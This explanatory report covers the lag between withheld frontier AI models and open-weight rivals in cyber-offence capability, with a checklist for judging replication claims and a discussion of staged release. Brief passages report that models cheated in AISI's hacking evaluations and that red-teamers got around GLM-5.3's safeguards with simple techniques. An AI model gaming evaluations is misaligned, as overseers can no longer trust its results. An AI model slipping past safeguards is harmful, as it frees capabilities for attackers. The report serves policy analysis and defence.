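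There is no clear evidence that the lag is shrinking. AISI found that it had narrowed in cybersecurity, but the comparison of 17 benchmarks found that it had grown since January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. SemiAnalysis divides the history of language models into three eras, each beginning with a new kind of model, and finds that open-weight models caught up in half the time in each era as in the one before. Three data points are too few to establish a trend, and the result depends on which models and tests one uses. In the latest era, an open-weight model passed Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, but passing GPT-5.2 took six months. On Raschka's index, DeepSeek-R1 caught up with OpenAI's first reasoning model in 130 days, while SemiAnalysis, using harder tests, thinks that only a later version of R1 caught up, after eight and a half months.

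### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

Two open-weight models that followed GLM-5.2 show how much the lag can vary between abilities. Moonshot presented Kimi K3 in July 2026, and Raschka's general index puts it 95 days behind closed models when its weights came out. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) jointly tested its hacking ability and found it far behind the best closed models. On the simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs, while the best closed models did so in six or seven.

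In another test, models had to exploit 41 known flaws in a component of the Chrome browser. The most serious outcome was running code of the model's choice on the target. The most capable models achieved this for an average of 20 flaws, while Kimi K3 never did.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and at first made it available only to selected security partners, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). By Z.ai's published scores, the model had caught up with Claude Mythos 5 at finding flaws but not at building working attacks. On a benchmark for finding known flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% and Mythos 5 scored 83.8%, as eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports. On the benchmark of Chrome flaws, which tests building working attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%.

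GLM-5.3 was still a big improvement on its predecessor. In the government tests, GLM-5.2 scored 21% to 24% on the Chrome benchmark. Differences between Z.ai's test conditions and the governments' may explain some of the increase, but probably not most of it. According to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model*, Z.ai kept the same base model and made all the improvements through post-training. AISI's July estimate described the best open-weight model then available, and a better one was released within weeks.

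Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, drew attention to the new model's risks in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote there in late September that models with abilities like those of Mythos Preview had "now arrived", five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. They meant that GLM-5.3 had the same kind of ability, which is a looser standard than an equal score.

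### Common mistakes in using a lag

Most estimates measure the lag from the date a closed model goes on sale. For a withheld capability, the lag should be measured from the date the lab first shows it. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview nine weeks before it began selling Fable 5, so a lag measured from the start of Fable 5 sales understates by nine weeks how long the abilities of Mythos Preview stayed out of reach. Labs also have models they haven't disclosed. SemiAnalysis notes that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. Open-weight developers presumably hold finished models for a while too, so the actual gap between open and closed developers is uncertain.

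An average also hides differences between fields. When Epoch AI tested whether models could understand photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, open-weight models were about seven months behind closed ones, compared with four months on Epoch's general index. Measuring the lag for a particular withheld capability therefore requires a test of that capability. AISI warns against applying its cybersecurity results to anything else.

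How much less an open-weight model can do depends on both the lag in months and how fast closed models improve. If closed models start improving twice as fast and the lag stays at four months, the difference in ability doubles. In early 2026 the average gap on Epoch AI's general index was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

A model can also be well behind closed models and still be good enough to do damage. According to Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 turned the security fixes in six Firefox releases into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 per release.

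Past lags are a poor guide to how long open models will take to match the next big advance. Epoch AI's average lag of 3.5 months covers both GPT-4, which open-weight models took about 14 months to match, and a period in 2024 when Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model. AISI says its own estimate doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

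Average lags can also mislead when researchers count only scores that open-weight models have already matched, because an ability that closed models gained and nobody else could reproduce would never enter the average. Raschka's December figure avoids this because it counts the best open-weight model's lag up to the date of measurement, so the lag keeps growing until a better open-weight model appears.

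### Inheriting the work by download

None of these measurements shows a small team catching up, because the open-weight models in them come from well-funded developers such as Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Amazon. According to CAISI, investors valued Z.ai at about $65 billion in July 2026, although its 2025 revenue was $105 million. Small companies that train their own models from scratch, such as Arcee, are much further behind.

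A small team inherits the developer's work by downloading the weights. Its wait for a withheld capability is therefore

(time until a well-funded developer matches it) + (time until that developer publishes the weights).

The second part can be very short. Moonshot presented Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. It had a commercial reason to hurry. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, reports that demand exceeded Moonshot's computing capacity within days and the company stopped accepting new subscribers. Publishing the weights would let other companies run the model on their own machines. The licence allows anyone to use, modify and distribute Kimi K3, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Some companies that sell access to the model need a separate agreement with Moonshot,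 but a team using it internally does not.

The developer can also decide not to publish. Small teams would then have only the last published model, which would fall further behind each day. The lag depends heavily on a few Chinese companies. By Raschka's figures, the best Chinese open-weight model was 93 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December 2026, and the best American one was 177 days behind. If Chinese developers had kept their recent models private, the lag for small teams would have been roughly twice as long.

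### Running a model at home

Downloading a leading open-weight model is easier than running it. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on data-centre chips, and Kimi K3 needs dozens of them. A team can rent such hardware, but the rental company could notice misuse and cut the team off. No rental company can do that if the model runs on the team's own computer.

In August 2025 Epoch AI reported that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best closed models within a year or less. That finding is now 16 months old, but Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, from February 2026, allows a rough check. Its 35 billion weights take up 17.5 gigabytes when stored at half a byte each, so they fit on a high-end gaming card with 24 gigabytes of memory. The model scores 144.9 on Epoch AI's general index, between Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025 (142.0) and OpenAI's o3 from April 2025 (147.3). That is a lag of 10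 to 12 months, so the finding seems to have held until early 2026.

The check favors the small model. Epoch AI scored the version that Alibaba hosts, but compressing the weights to fit a gaming card usually lowers quality somewhat. The overall score may also overstate how well a small model does on long tasks.

If the pattern continues, a model running on a home computer will match Fable 5's general ability by about June 2027. This projection is less certain than the earlier results because closed models have improved a great deal since Qwen 3.5 Flash came out, and small models would have to improve just as fast to stay a year behind.

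## How to judge a replication claim, with Claude Mythos Preview as the example

Outsiders often claim to have matched a withheld model long before anyone has measured the replication gap. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Within two days, the security company AISLE had published tests in which small, cheap models analysed some of the same software flaws as Mythos Preview. On 14 April another security company, Vidoc Security, said it had reproduced Anthropic's findings with public models. Taken at face value, these claims put the gap at a week. But independent tests suggest that even OpenAI needed about five months to pull clearly ahead of Mythos Preview, and by December none had shown a downloadable model catching up.

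### What Anthropic claimed and what outsiders could check

Anthropic claimed a leap both in finding unknown software flaws and in building exploits, which are working attacks that use such flaws. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) warns against confusing the two abilities.

As evidence, Anthropic described a few flaws the model had found in widely used programs, which their maintainers had since fixed. It also published benchmark scores and said the model had found thousands of other serious flaws. It kept over 99% of these secret because nobody had fixed them yet, and published only digital fingerprints so that it could later prove it already had the findings. Outsiders could inspect the fixed examples but had to trust Anthropic about the rest.

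The security expert Bruce Schneier compared the announcement to a highlight reel. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, he notes that Anthropic reported 89% agreement between security contractors and the model's severity ratings, but did not report how often the model flagged sound code as flawed.

AISI had access to the model and ran its own tests. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level tasks. It was also the first model to complete the 32-step attack on a simulated company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best. These results confirmed that Mythos Preview was ahead, at least against a weakly protected network with no defenders.

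### The two replication attempts

In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Stanislav Fort, AISLE's founder, describes giving eight small or cheap models the relevant piece of code from two of Anthropic's examples. Most were open-weight. The smallest uses 3.6 billion weights for each token and costs $0.11 per million tokens. Each model got one attempt at each example, with no tools.

All eight models spotted the flaw that Anthropic had made the centrepiece of its announcement, which was in the operating system FreeBSD. Fort gave each model a different grade, from A+ to F, for its answer on a subtler flaw in another operating system, OpenBSD. One model worked out the whole problem, while another that had done well on FreeBSD declared the OpenBSD code safe.

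Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* (2026) tested two stronger models that anyone could pay to use, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, inside a free coding agent called opencode. The company ran each model three times on each of five Anthropic examples, for 30 runs in all. Scanning a file cost less than $30.

| Program with the flaw | AISLE's eight models | Claude Opus 4.6 (Vidoc) | GPT-5.4 (Vidoc) |
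|---|---|---|---|
| FreeBSD | All found it | 3 of 3 runs | 3 of 3 runs |
| OpenBSD | One explained it fully | 3 of 3 runs | 0 of 3 runs |
| Botan (encryption) | Not tested | 3 of 3 runs | 3 of 3 runs |
| FFmpeg (video) | Not tested | Partial | Partial |
| wolfSSL (encryption) | Not tested | Partial | Partial |

"Partial" means the model produced useful leads but did not identify the flaw. Vidoc's headline is therefore accurate for three of the five examples, and for one of those it is accurate only for Opus 4.6.

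### Did the models know where to look?

Fort gave AISLE's models the faulty code, already cut out of the program, and often a hint about what to consider. He acknowledges that the scores are an upper limit on what the same models would achieve if they had to search a whole program. One commenter in the online discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared the task to telling a needle from a single straw, instead of finding it in a haystack.

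Fort replies that good scaffolding narrows the search in the same way, by picking out promising pieces of code and passing them to a model one at a time. This reasonably describes how such systems work, including Anthropic's. But when the answer isn't known in advance, scaffolding also passes on thousands of harmless pieces, and Fort's first tests on Anthropic's examples included no harmless pieces.

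Vidoc's test was harder. The company told the models which file to examine, but the models divided it into parts themselves. A separate agent then reviewed each part and could open other files to check its suspicions. The FreeBSD file had 42 parts, so the agents had to recognise the one that mattered.

Choosing the file for the model still removes much of the work. Fort says a large program often has hundreds of thousands of files. At just under $30 each, scanning 100,000 of them would cost almost $3 million. To reduce such costs, Anthropic's system first ranks files by how promising they look. Vidoc didn't test whether public models would have ranked the right file high enough for them to examine it.

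### False alarms on corrected code

After AISLE published its results, a reader named Chase Brower gave one of the small models the corrected FreeBSD code. The model still reported a flaw. Fort called this a fair test and repeated it with six models, three times each.

All six models found the flaw in every run on the original code, but they raised false alarms in 12 of 18 runs on the corrected code. Only OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120b was right about the corrected code every time, and three models were wrong every time. The perfect scores on FreeBSD are weak evidence by themselves, because a model that calls everything dangerous would also have found the original flaw in every run.

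False alarms matter more in a real search because most code is sound. Suppose that a fraction *b* of the pieces of code contain a flaw, and that a model flags a flawed piece with probability *s* and a sound one with probability *f*. The share of its alarms that are real is then

*bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

Suppose a program has 10,000 pieces, ten of them flawed. A model that catches every flaw but also flags two-thirds of the sound pieces would raise 6,660 false alarms, and only one alarm in 667 would be real. Ordinary code is probably easier to recognize as sound than newly repaired code, which looks almost the same as the flawed version. But even a model that flagged only 5% of the sound pieces would raise about 500 false alarms.

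Fort argues that this is why the surrounding system matters, because other parts of it can check each alarm. That may well be right, but it changes the claim. AISLE's test didn't show that the small models could do the job alone, and it didn't include the checking system.

Vidoc's article gives no count of false alarms. Anthropic hasn't published a full count for Mythos Preview either, and the available evidence is mixed. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, received five reports from the model. One identified a minor flaw, and the other four were false alarms. But Epoch AI reports that both the maintainers and the internet company Cloudflare said the model raised few false alarms.

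### Finding a flaw and showing that it is usable

Neither company tried to build a working attack. Fort asked models to explain in writing how someone might use the FreeBSD flaw and graded the answers without running anything. The forum article *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* likens this to asking someone to describe how a lockpick might work, without having them make one and try it. Vidoc says its results don't show equal ability to build complete attacks.

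This omission is serious because the model's ability to build attacks was one of Anthropic's main reasons for withholding it. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains this and reports results on two new benchmarks from academic researchers. On ExploitBench, which uses 41 known flaws in a component of the Chrome browser, Mythos Preview gained full control of the component through 21 of them. No other model gained full control with the standard software, though one did so for two flaws with its developer's own software.

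In ExploitGym, a model has two hours to turn each of 898 known flaws into a working attack. Mythos Preview succeeded with 157 and Opus 4.6 with 15. Both used the same Claude software, so the difference probably comes from the models themselves. Opus 4.6 had done best in Vidoc's tests, so a model can be good at recognising flaws and still be about a tenth as successful as Mythos Preview at exploiting them.

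Anthropic ran its own models on both ExploitBench and ExploitGym, and the ExploitBench team then checked the results and records for its benchmark. The totals also depend on the scoring rules. Mythos Preview's ExploitGym score would rise from 157 to 226 if it included attacks that used a different flaw from the intended one.

*AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (Johnson, 2026) reports that XBOW, a company that sells automated security testing, judged Mythos Preview excellent at finding flaws but less effective at exploiting them. The model did much worse in XBOW's tests when it couldn't interact with the live website. XBOW's judgment doesn't necessarily conflict with the evidence from ExploitBench and ExploitGym that attacks were the model's greater strength, because those tests concern other kinds of software and give the model a flaw to work on.

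### Results on code nobody had solved

The showcased flaws were already public when AISLE and Vidoc tested them. The models had probably not seen the answers in training, since the models with known release dates came out before the announcement. But the testers knew that every example contained a flaw and what a correct answer looked like.

AISLE has better evidence from its commercial system, which has searched real programs since mid-2025. The company counts more than 180 flaws confirmed by outsiders in over 30 projects, including 15 in OpenSSL, the encryption software behind much of the web. In a later article, *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, Fort says AISLE also searched FreeBSD after Anthropic had finished there and found three more flaws, which independent reviewers confirmed. The system found these flaws without anyone pointing it to the code.

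Fort concluded on LessWrong that AISLE had clearly outperformed Mythos on FreeBSD. The three flaws don't show that, because whoever searches second can find only what the first search missed. If a program had 100 flaws and the first system found 80, a second system that finds any given flaw only 15% of the time would still find about three of the other 20. A fair comparison would have both systems search the same untouched code on the same budget.

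This success is also weak evidence about what small models can do. Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) reports that AISLE's system combines proprietary models with open-source ones that AISLE has trained further on its own security expertise. In the discussion under *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, Fort complained that its author was confusing AISLE's "toy experiments with tiny models" with the performance of its full system. The author replied that Fort's first article had based its claim about small models on short pieces of code with hints. Both have a point, and readers who saw only the headline about small models could not tell those experiments apart from the full system's results.

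### How much each attempt reproduced

Vidoc met the first of the four standards of success for part of the claim, because it repeated three published discoveries when given the right file. AISLE's small models did not meet even that standard, because they only had to recognise a flaw in code that someone had already found. Neither company ran a benchmark that would have allowed a comparison of scores.

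AISLE's commercial system comes closest to the third standard, matching the ability on unseen tasks. It has found many previously unknown flaws, but nobody can tell whether it matches Mythos Preview without a direct comparison. Its results are in finding and fixing flaws, and it hasn't publicly shown the same ability to build attacks. On the fourth standard, AISLE's customers presumably find the system reliable and affordable enough to pay for, but it hasn't published a cost per confirmed flaw.

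Each of the three companies gained from its own account. AISLE sells a system built around models, and Fort concluded that the system matters more than the model. Vidoc ended its article with a pitch for its product. Anthropic gained attention and a reputation for caution, and it may also have had another reason to wait. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* cites a Financial Times report that the company was holding the model back until it had enough computing power to serve customers. These interests don't make the results false. AISLE also published its full records and added the embarrassing test on corrected code, which many companies would not have done.

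### Does the system matter more than the model?

For finding flaws, the system around the model matters a lot. In an Anthropic experiment that Johnson describes, AI agents searched 15 open-source projects for flaws. Agents working separately found 21, while agents that shared information found 266 but used about four times as many tokens. The experiment used both Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.8, so better organisation can help even a very strong model.

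Epoch AI also found no clear proof that Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at finding flaws. The number of serious flaws reported by 21 notable organisations was 142% above its 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use of its models to the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding. The lead maintainer of curl, which other AI tools had already searched, saw no evidence that Mythos Preview found flaws to a "more advanced degree" than those tools had.

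The model seems to matter more for building attacks. Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks, most of which measure the ability to build attacks, and put Mythos Preview around seven months ahead of the existing trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5, which came out the same month, was about three months ahead of the trend.

The two abilities also overlap. Turning a suspected flaw into a working attack proves that the flaw is real, and Epoch AI thinks this is partly why Mythos Preview raised fewer false alarms. A defender with a cheaper model can replace some of that ability with other checks or human labour, but this is harder for an attacker who needs the working attack itself.

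AISLE and Vidoc were therefore right that public models could already do much of the work of finding flaws, and that defenders had no reason to wait for an invitation to use Mythos Preview. But their tests gave no good reason to think that outsiders had the ability that most worried Anthropic.

### When other models caught up

The first apparent match came within weeks, when GPT-5.5 completed AISI's simulated network attack in three of ten attempts, the same as Mythos Preview in its first test. But that test used an early version of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version succeeded in six of ten attempts. The newer version also completed a second simulation, which no model had solved before, in three of ten attempts.

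Six successes against three is weak evidence on its own, since two equally good models could differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. But Epoch AI also found, on a wider set of tests, that the newer version was much stronger than GPT-5.5 at building attacks. People who called the two models equal were often looking at results for the early version, or at benchmarks so easy that both models scored near the maximum.

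OpenAI then closed the gap. Mythos Preview had scored 29.2% on CyScenarioBench, the outside evaluator Irregular's test of complete attacks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 59% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, just under five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Mathrubhumi, an Indian news outlet, reported that GPT-6 Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench.

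By December AISI had a much harder test, a network called Zero Energy. Unlike AISI's earlier networks, it had no deliberate weak path for models to find, and it followed many of the practices that security experts recommend. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke into it in every completed run without human help, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs, at a median cost of $168, and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11, at $429.

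AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so a member of the public using either one would not get the same results. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that the network had no security team watching it and that a setup error gave the model a head start. AISI hasn't reported running Mythos Preview on Zero Energy, so the evidence that the Astra models are ahead of Mythos Preview comes from comparing different tests. The gap is large enough that these caveats are unlikely to reverse it.

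These models come from a frontier lab. The open-weight Kimi K3 did worse on AISI's older network than even the early version of Mythos Preview. The newer GLM-5.3 is closer, but it is estimated to trail closed models by six to seven months in cybersecurity, which would still put it level with models released before Mythos Preview. By December, a small outside team could buy access to a model stronger than Mythos Preview, with safeguards on, but there was no independent evidence that it could download one as capable as Mythos Preview.

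### A checklist for the next claim

1. **Which ability did the lab withhold, and did the outsiders test that one?** Finding a flaw is not the same as using it.
2. **Which version of the lab's model is the comparison with?** Check that both sides had similar software, computing budgets and numbers of attempts.
3. **What did the testers give the model?** A short excerpt is easier than a file, and a file is much easier than a whole program.
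4. **How often was it wrong on cases with nothing to find?** If nobody tested any, ignore a perfect detection rate.
5. **Did anyone confirm the result by running it?** A plausible explanation, or a high grade for one, isn't enough.
6. **Were the tasks new to both the model and its builders?** Problems that the lab has already published show only that outsiders can repeat a known result.
7. **Did anyone look for cheating?** AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability.
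8. **What did each confirmed success cost?** Include failed runs and the time people spent checking the output.
9. **What do the people making the claim sell?** Ask this about the lab as well, and give more weight to anyone who publishes full records.
10. **Who could do the same tomorrow?** A specialist company's private system doesn't put the ability within reach of every small team.

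## Deciding how long to hold a model back

A lab can rarely keep a capability to itself permanently, but it can influence how soon others get it. In a staged release, a lab gives access in steps, by model size, user or function, with time between the steps. The delay also keeps the model from everyone who would have used it well, so it is worthwhile only if somebody uses the time to prepare.

### What OpenAI learned from GPT-2

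OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes between February and November 2019, each two to three times as large as the one before. It used the pauses to study how people might misuse the model. When it released a smaller version in August, OpenAI wrote that it planned to publish the full model in a few months, but that misuse of the smaller version or its research partners' findings could change the plan. The partners, four research institutions, were studying whether readers believed text from both models, how extremists might use it, how biased it was and how well software could detect it.

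One of the three lessons OpenAI drew was that labs can coordinate, though with difficulty. Hugging Face and the Allen Institute for AI had chosen similar staged releases for their own models, but coordinating required talking candidly about proprietary systems, and it was often unclear whom to contact.

GPT-2's text could also fool people. In one group of readers, 72% judged its articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had helped select the samples, as a propagandist would.

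OpenAI also learned that detecting machine-written text was hard. The best existing detectors were about 95% accurate, and OpenAI thought a useful one would need to be at least 99.9% accurate. If 100 of 10,000 articles are machine-written, a detector with 95% accuracy would catch 95 of them but also flag 495 articles written by humans. A detector with 99.9% accuracy would wrongly flag only about ten.

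The nine months produced a good description of the problem but no reliable defence. Waiting longer would have gained little, because OpenGPT-2 had been public since August.

### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls the period between a capability's first demonstration and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". During this limited time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can still prepare. Toner thinks that trying to restrict a fixed level of ability forever would fail, because the cost of reaching it keeps falling.

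Toner describes two ways to lengthen the buffer, the time defenders have to prepare before a capability becomes widely available. Limited, targeted restrictions can delay wide availability. Better forecasting can help defenders learn earlier what to prepare for, sometimes before any model has the capability. Toner judged that the buffer for AI that helps novices make known pathogens had already begun, because OpenAI had reported that its models were "on the cusp" of doing so.

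Toner suggests using the time to train the operators of critical infrastructure, build defensive software with the best available models, and plan how to recover from a major attack. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) sorts such measures by the point at which they interrupt an attack. A company facing fake emails written by AI, for example, can make its employees' contact details harder to find, train staff to recognise the emails, and plant false documents so that stolen files are worth less.

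The buffer can also end without warning. Toner points out that a new technique could suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking.

### Turning a lag into usable time

Defenders can't use the whole lag between closed and open models. They first have to get access, and their repairs then have to reach users. If outsiders catch up after *L* months, defenders get access after *A* months and each repair takes *R* months to reach users, then

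time left = *L* − *A* − *R*.

AISI estimated in July 2026 that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months in cybersecurity. If defenders get access after one month and repairs take three months to reach users, defenders have zero to three months to search for flaws. If open models catch up in month four, any flaw found after the first day of access will still be unrepaired when attackers get the same ability.

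| Case | Outsiders catch up after | Defenders get access after | Repairs take | Months left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's 2026 estimate | 4 to 7 | 1 | 3 | 0 to 3 |
| AISI's estimate for most of 2025 | 6 to 10 | 1 | 3 | 2 to 6 |
| The weights leak after two months | 2 | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| Defenders get access immediately | 4 to 7 | 0 | 3 | 1 to 4 |
| Repairs take only one month | 4 to 7 | 1 | 1 | 2 to 5 |

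A negative number means attackers have the capability before the earliest repairs arrive. In 2023, Meta shared its Llama model with researchers on request, and Bernardi and colleagues note that it leaked onto the open internet a week later. Most defenders would barely have started repairs by then.

Overestimating the lag is a less dramatic mistake but probably a more common one. A lab that relied on AISI's 2025 figures would have expected two to six months for searching and had two or three months less than that. Since an unrepaired flaw usually does more harm than an early repair, it makes sense to plan for the low end of the range, though that may be too pessimistic for a jump as big as Mythos Preview's.

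A lab has little control over how fast outsiders catch up, but it can give defenders access sooner and help them make repairs. In the example, cutting repair time from three months to one helps twice as much as giving access immediately.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic shared Mythos Preview with about 50 organisations through Project Glasswing to find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar model. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from 22 May, the company and these partners had already found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

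Anthropic also searched for flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of them maintained by volunteers. It published the status of the serious flaws as of 22 May.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview rated as serious | 6,202 |
| Reviewers had checked | 1,752 |
| Reviewers confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Reviewers confirmed as real and serious | 1,094 |
| Anthropic had reported to maintainers | 530 |
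| Maintainers had fixed | 75 |

Holding a model back for longer helps only if there are enough people to check each finding, write a report and design a repair. Only 14% of the 530 flaws Anthropic reported had a fix, and the 530 include some it passed on unchecked because maintainers had asked for them. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up.

Anthropic put the average time to fix a serious flaw at two weeks. That average is probably too low if it counts only finished fixes, since 455 of the 530 flaws were still open. But many of the reports were recent, and Anthropic may have missed fixes that maintainers made without announcing them. Researchers conventionally keep a new flaw secret for 90 days, or for about 45 days after a fix is released so that users have time to install it. Three months is therefore a reasonable estimate for the whole process.

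*Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) warns that attackers can now also act on a published patch faster. Users therefore have less time to install it.

On 2 June Anthropic opened Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations, each of which had to meet its security requirements, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). They included companies in power, water, healthcare and communications. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also got access.

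The number of repairs this produced is unclear. After five months, the security company VulnCheck examined Anthropic's public record of the open-source work and could not match the entries to the stated total of 421 fixes. The main list had 82 flaws with a standard public identifier, but the separate list of such flaws had only 70. Anthropic had updated the record only twice, in bulk, so its dates don't show when each result came in, and outsiders can't work out how many repairs came in time. VulnCheck still considers tools like Claude very useful for finding flaws.

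### Opening access by user and by function

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both require organisations to register before using the models that are best at exploiting flaws. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that in June OpenAI made its security model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, more capable and less likely to refuse requests. The model outperformed Claude Mythos 5 on key benchmarks. Defenders whom Anthropic had not chosen could therefore apply to OpenAI instead.

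Anthropic then opened access for some uses but not others. It wrote on 22 May that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to release a model like Mythos Preview to the public. Eighteen days later it put Claude Fable 5 on sale, with an older model answering requests on blocked topics. The safeguards may have been nearly ready in May, or Anthropic may have accepted weaker ones than it first had in mind. It said testing had found no universal way around them. Dianne Penn, a product manager at Anthropic, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch, so the safeguards would also block some legitimate security and scientific work.

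Releasing a model this way means the delay can differ between users. Most customers got the model's general abilities after nine weeks, while its most dangerous uses stayed restricted.

Governments may get access earlier still. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions* (October 2026) reports that a US executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would let the government examine top models up to 30 days before release. Thirty days is enough for a round of tests but only a third of the time repairs take in the example above.

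### Z.ai's two-week delay

When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, it held back the weights. Its model card, *GLM-5.3*, says that hacking ability "developed faster than we expected" during training. According to the journalists Baptista and Chen, besides giving security partners early access, the company planned to restrict the most sensitive functions to verified users through a "trusted access" programme. The weights appeared two weeks later, on 28 August (Cornelißen, 2026, *GLM-5.3*).

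Anthropic says that writing a repair alone takes about two weeks, so Z.ai's two-week delay left its partners little chance to use GLM-5.3 to find many flaws and get the repairs to users before 28 August. The delay allowed safety testing, but the safeguards were weak. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, used simple techniques to get around them between 64% and 100% of the time.

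Once the weights were public, Z.ai could verify only the users of its own service. The download page later showed about 410,000 downloads of GLM-5.3 in a month. Running the model takes at least 217 gigabytes of memory, according to Cornelißen. Since it has 753 billion weights, that figure must be for a heavily compressed copy, but a small team could run that copy on three or four rented data-centre chips.

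Defenders had 143 days between Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of GLM-5.3's weights. The buffer for finding flaws had probably ended by then, in late August, but defenders still had some time before the full ability to build attacks became freely available. By Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 was as good as the best closed models at finding flaws. In two hours per task, it built working attacks for 105 of 869 known flaws. Mythos Preview had managed 157 of 898 in an earlier version of that test, though the two teams measured time differently. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once in tests by the security company Irregular. That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, but it was still behind the leading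 models.

### Defences that take years

A delay of a few months can make a real difference for web browsers, which update themselves on most users' computers, but it matters much less for equipment that nobody updates. A commentator quoted in SecureWorld's *Alert* expects cheap hacking models to do the most harm to industrial systems and connected devices such as old security cameras, door controls and heating systems. Owners of this equipment often don't know exactly what they have installed and rarely patch it. If an operator replaces such equipment every ten years, an extra six months lets it replace about a twentieth of it.

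Defences against disease take even longer to build. The first COVID-19 vaccines were authorised about 11 months after the virus's genome was published, which was a record, and their developers had almost unlimited funding and only one known virus to target. Most people then waited longer for a dose. Toner wants a universal flu vaccine and drugs that work against many viruses, which scientists have pursued for years without finishing. Better ventilation would slow the spread of many airborne diseases, but it has to be installed building by building. A country that refitted 10% of its buildings each year would finish 5% in six months.

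Some biological defences are faster. Companies that sell DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences, and governments can stockpile protective equipment. Misuse also takes longer in biology, because an attacker still has to do the laboratory work. But if the defence takes ten years, holding back a finished model for six months achieves very little. Toner's second method matters more here, because governments can start work on vaccines and ventilation as soon as a forecast is good enough, without waiting for an AI lab to announce the capability.

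### Objections to withholding

Critics say that withholding favours large companies. The first Glasswing partners included Apple, Google and Microsoft. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined to name the 150 organisations it added in June, so outsiders can't judge whether it chose well. The usual reply is that everyone who uses Firefox benefits when Mozilla fixes it. That is true of shared software, but a hospital with a program that only it uses doesn't benefit unless it also has access to the model.

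Public models partly offset this disadvantage. Anthropic reports that in three weeks its business customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws, mostly in their own code, which they could change without waiting for a volunteer. Smaller organisations without security staff would find this harder. Funding people to check and repair software may help them more than an invitation to use Mythos.

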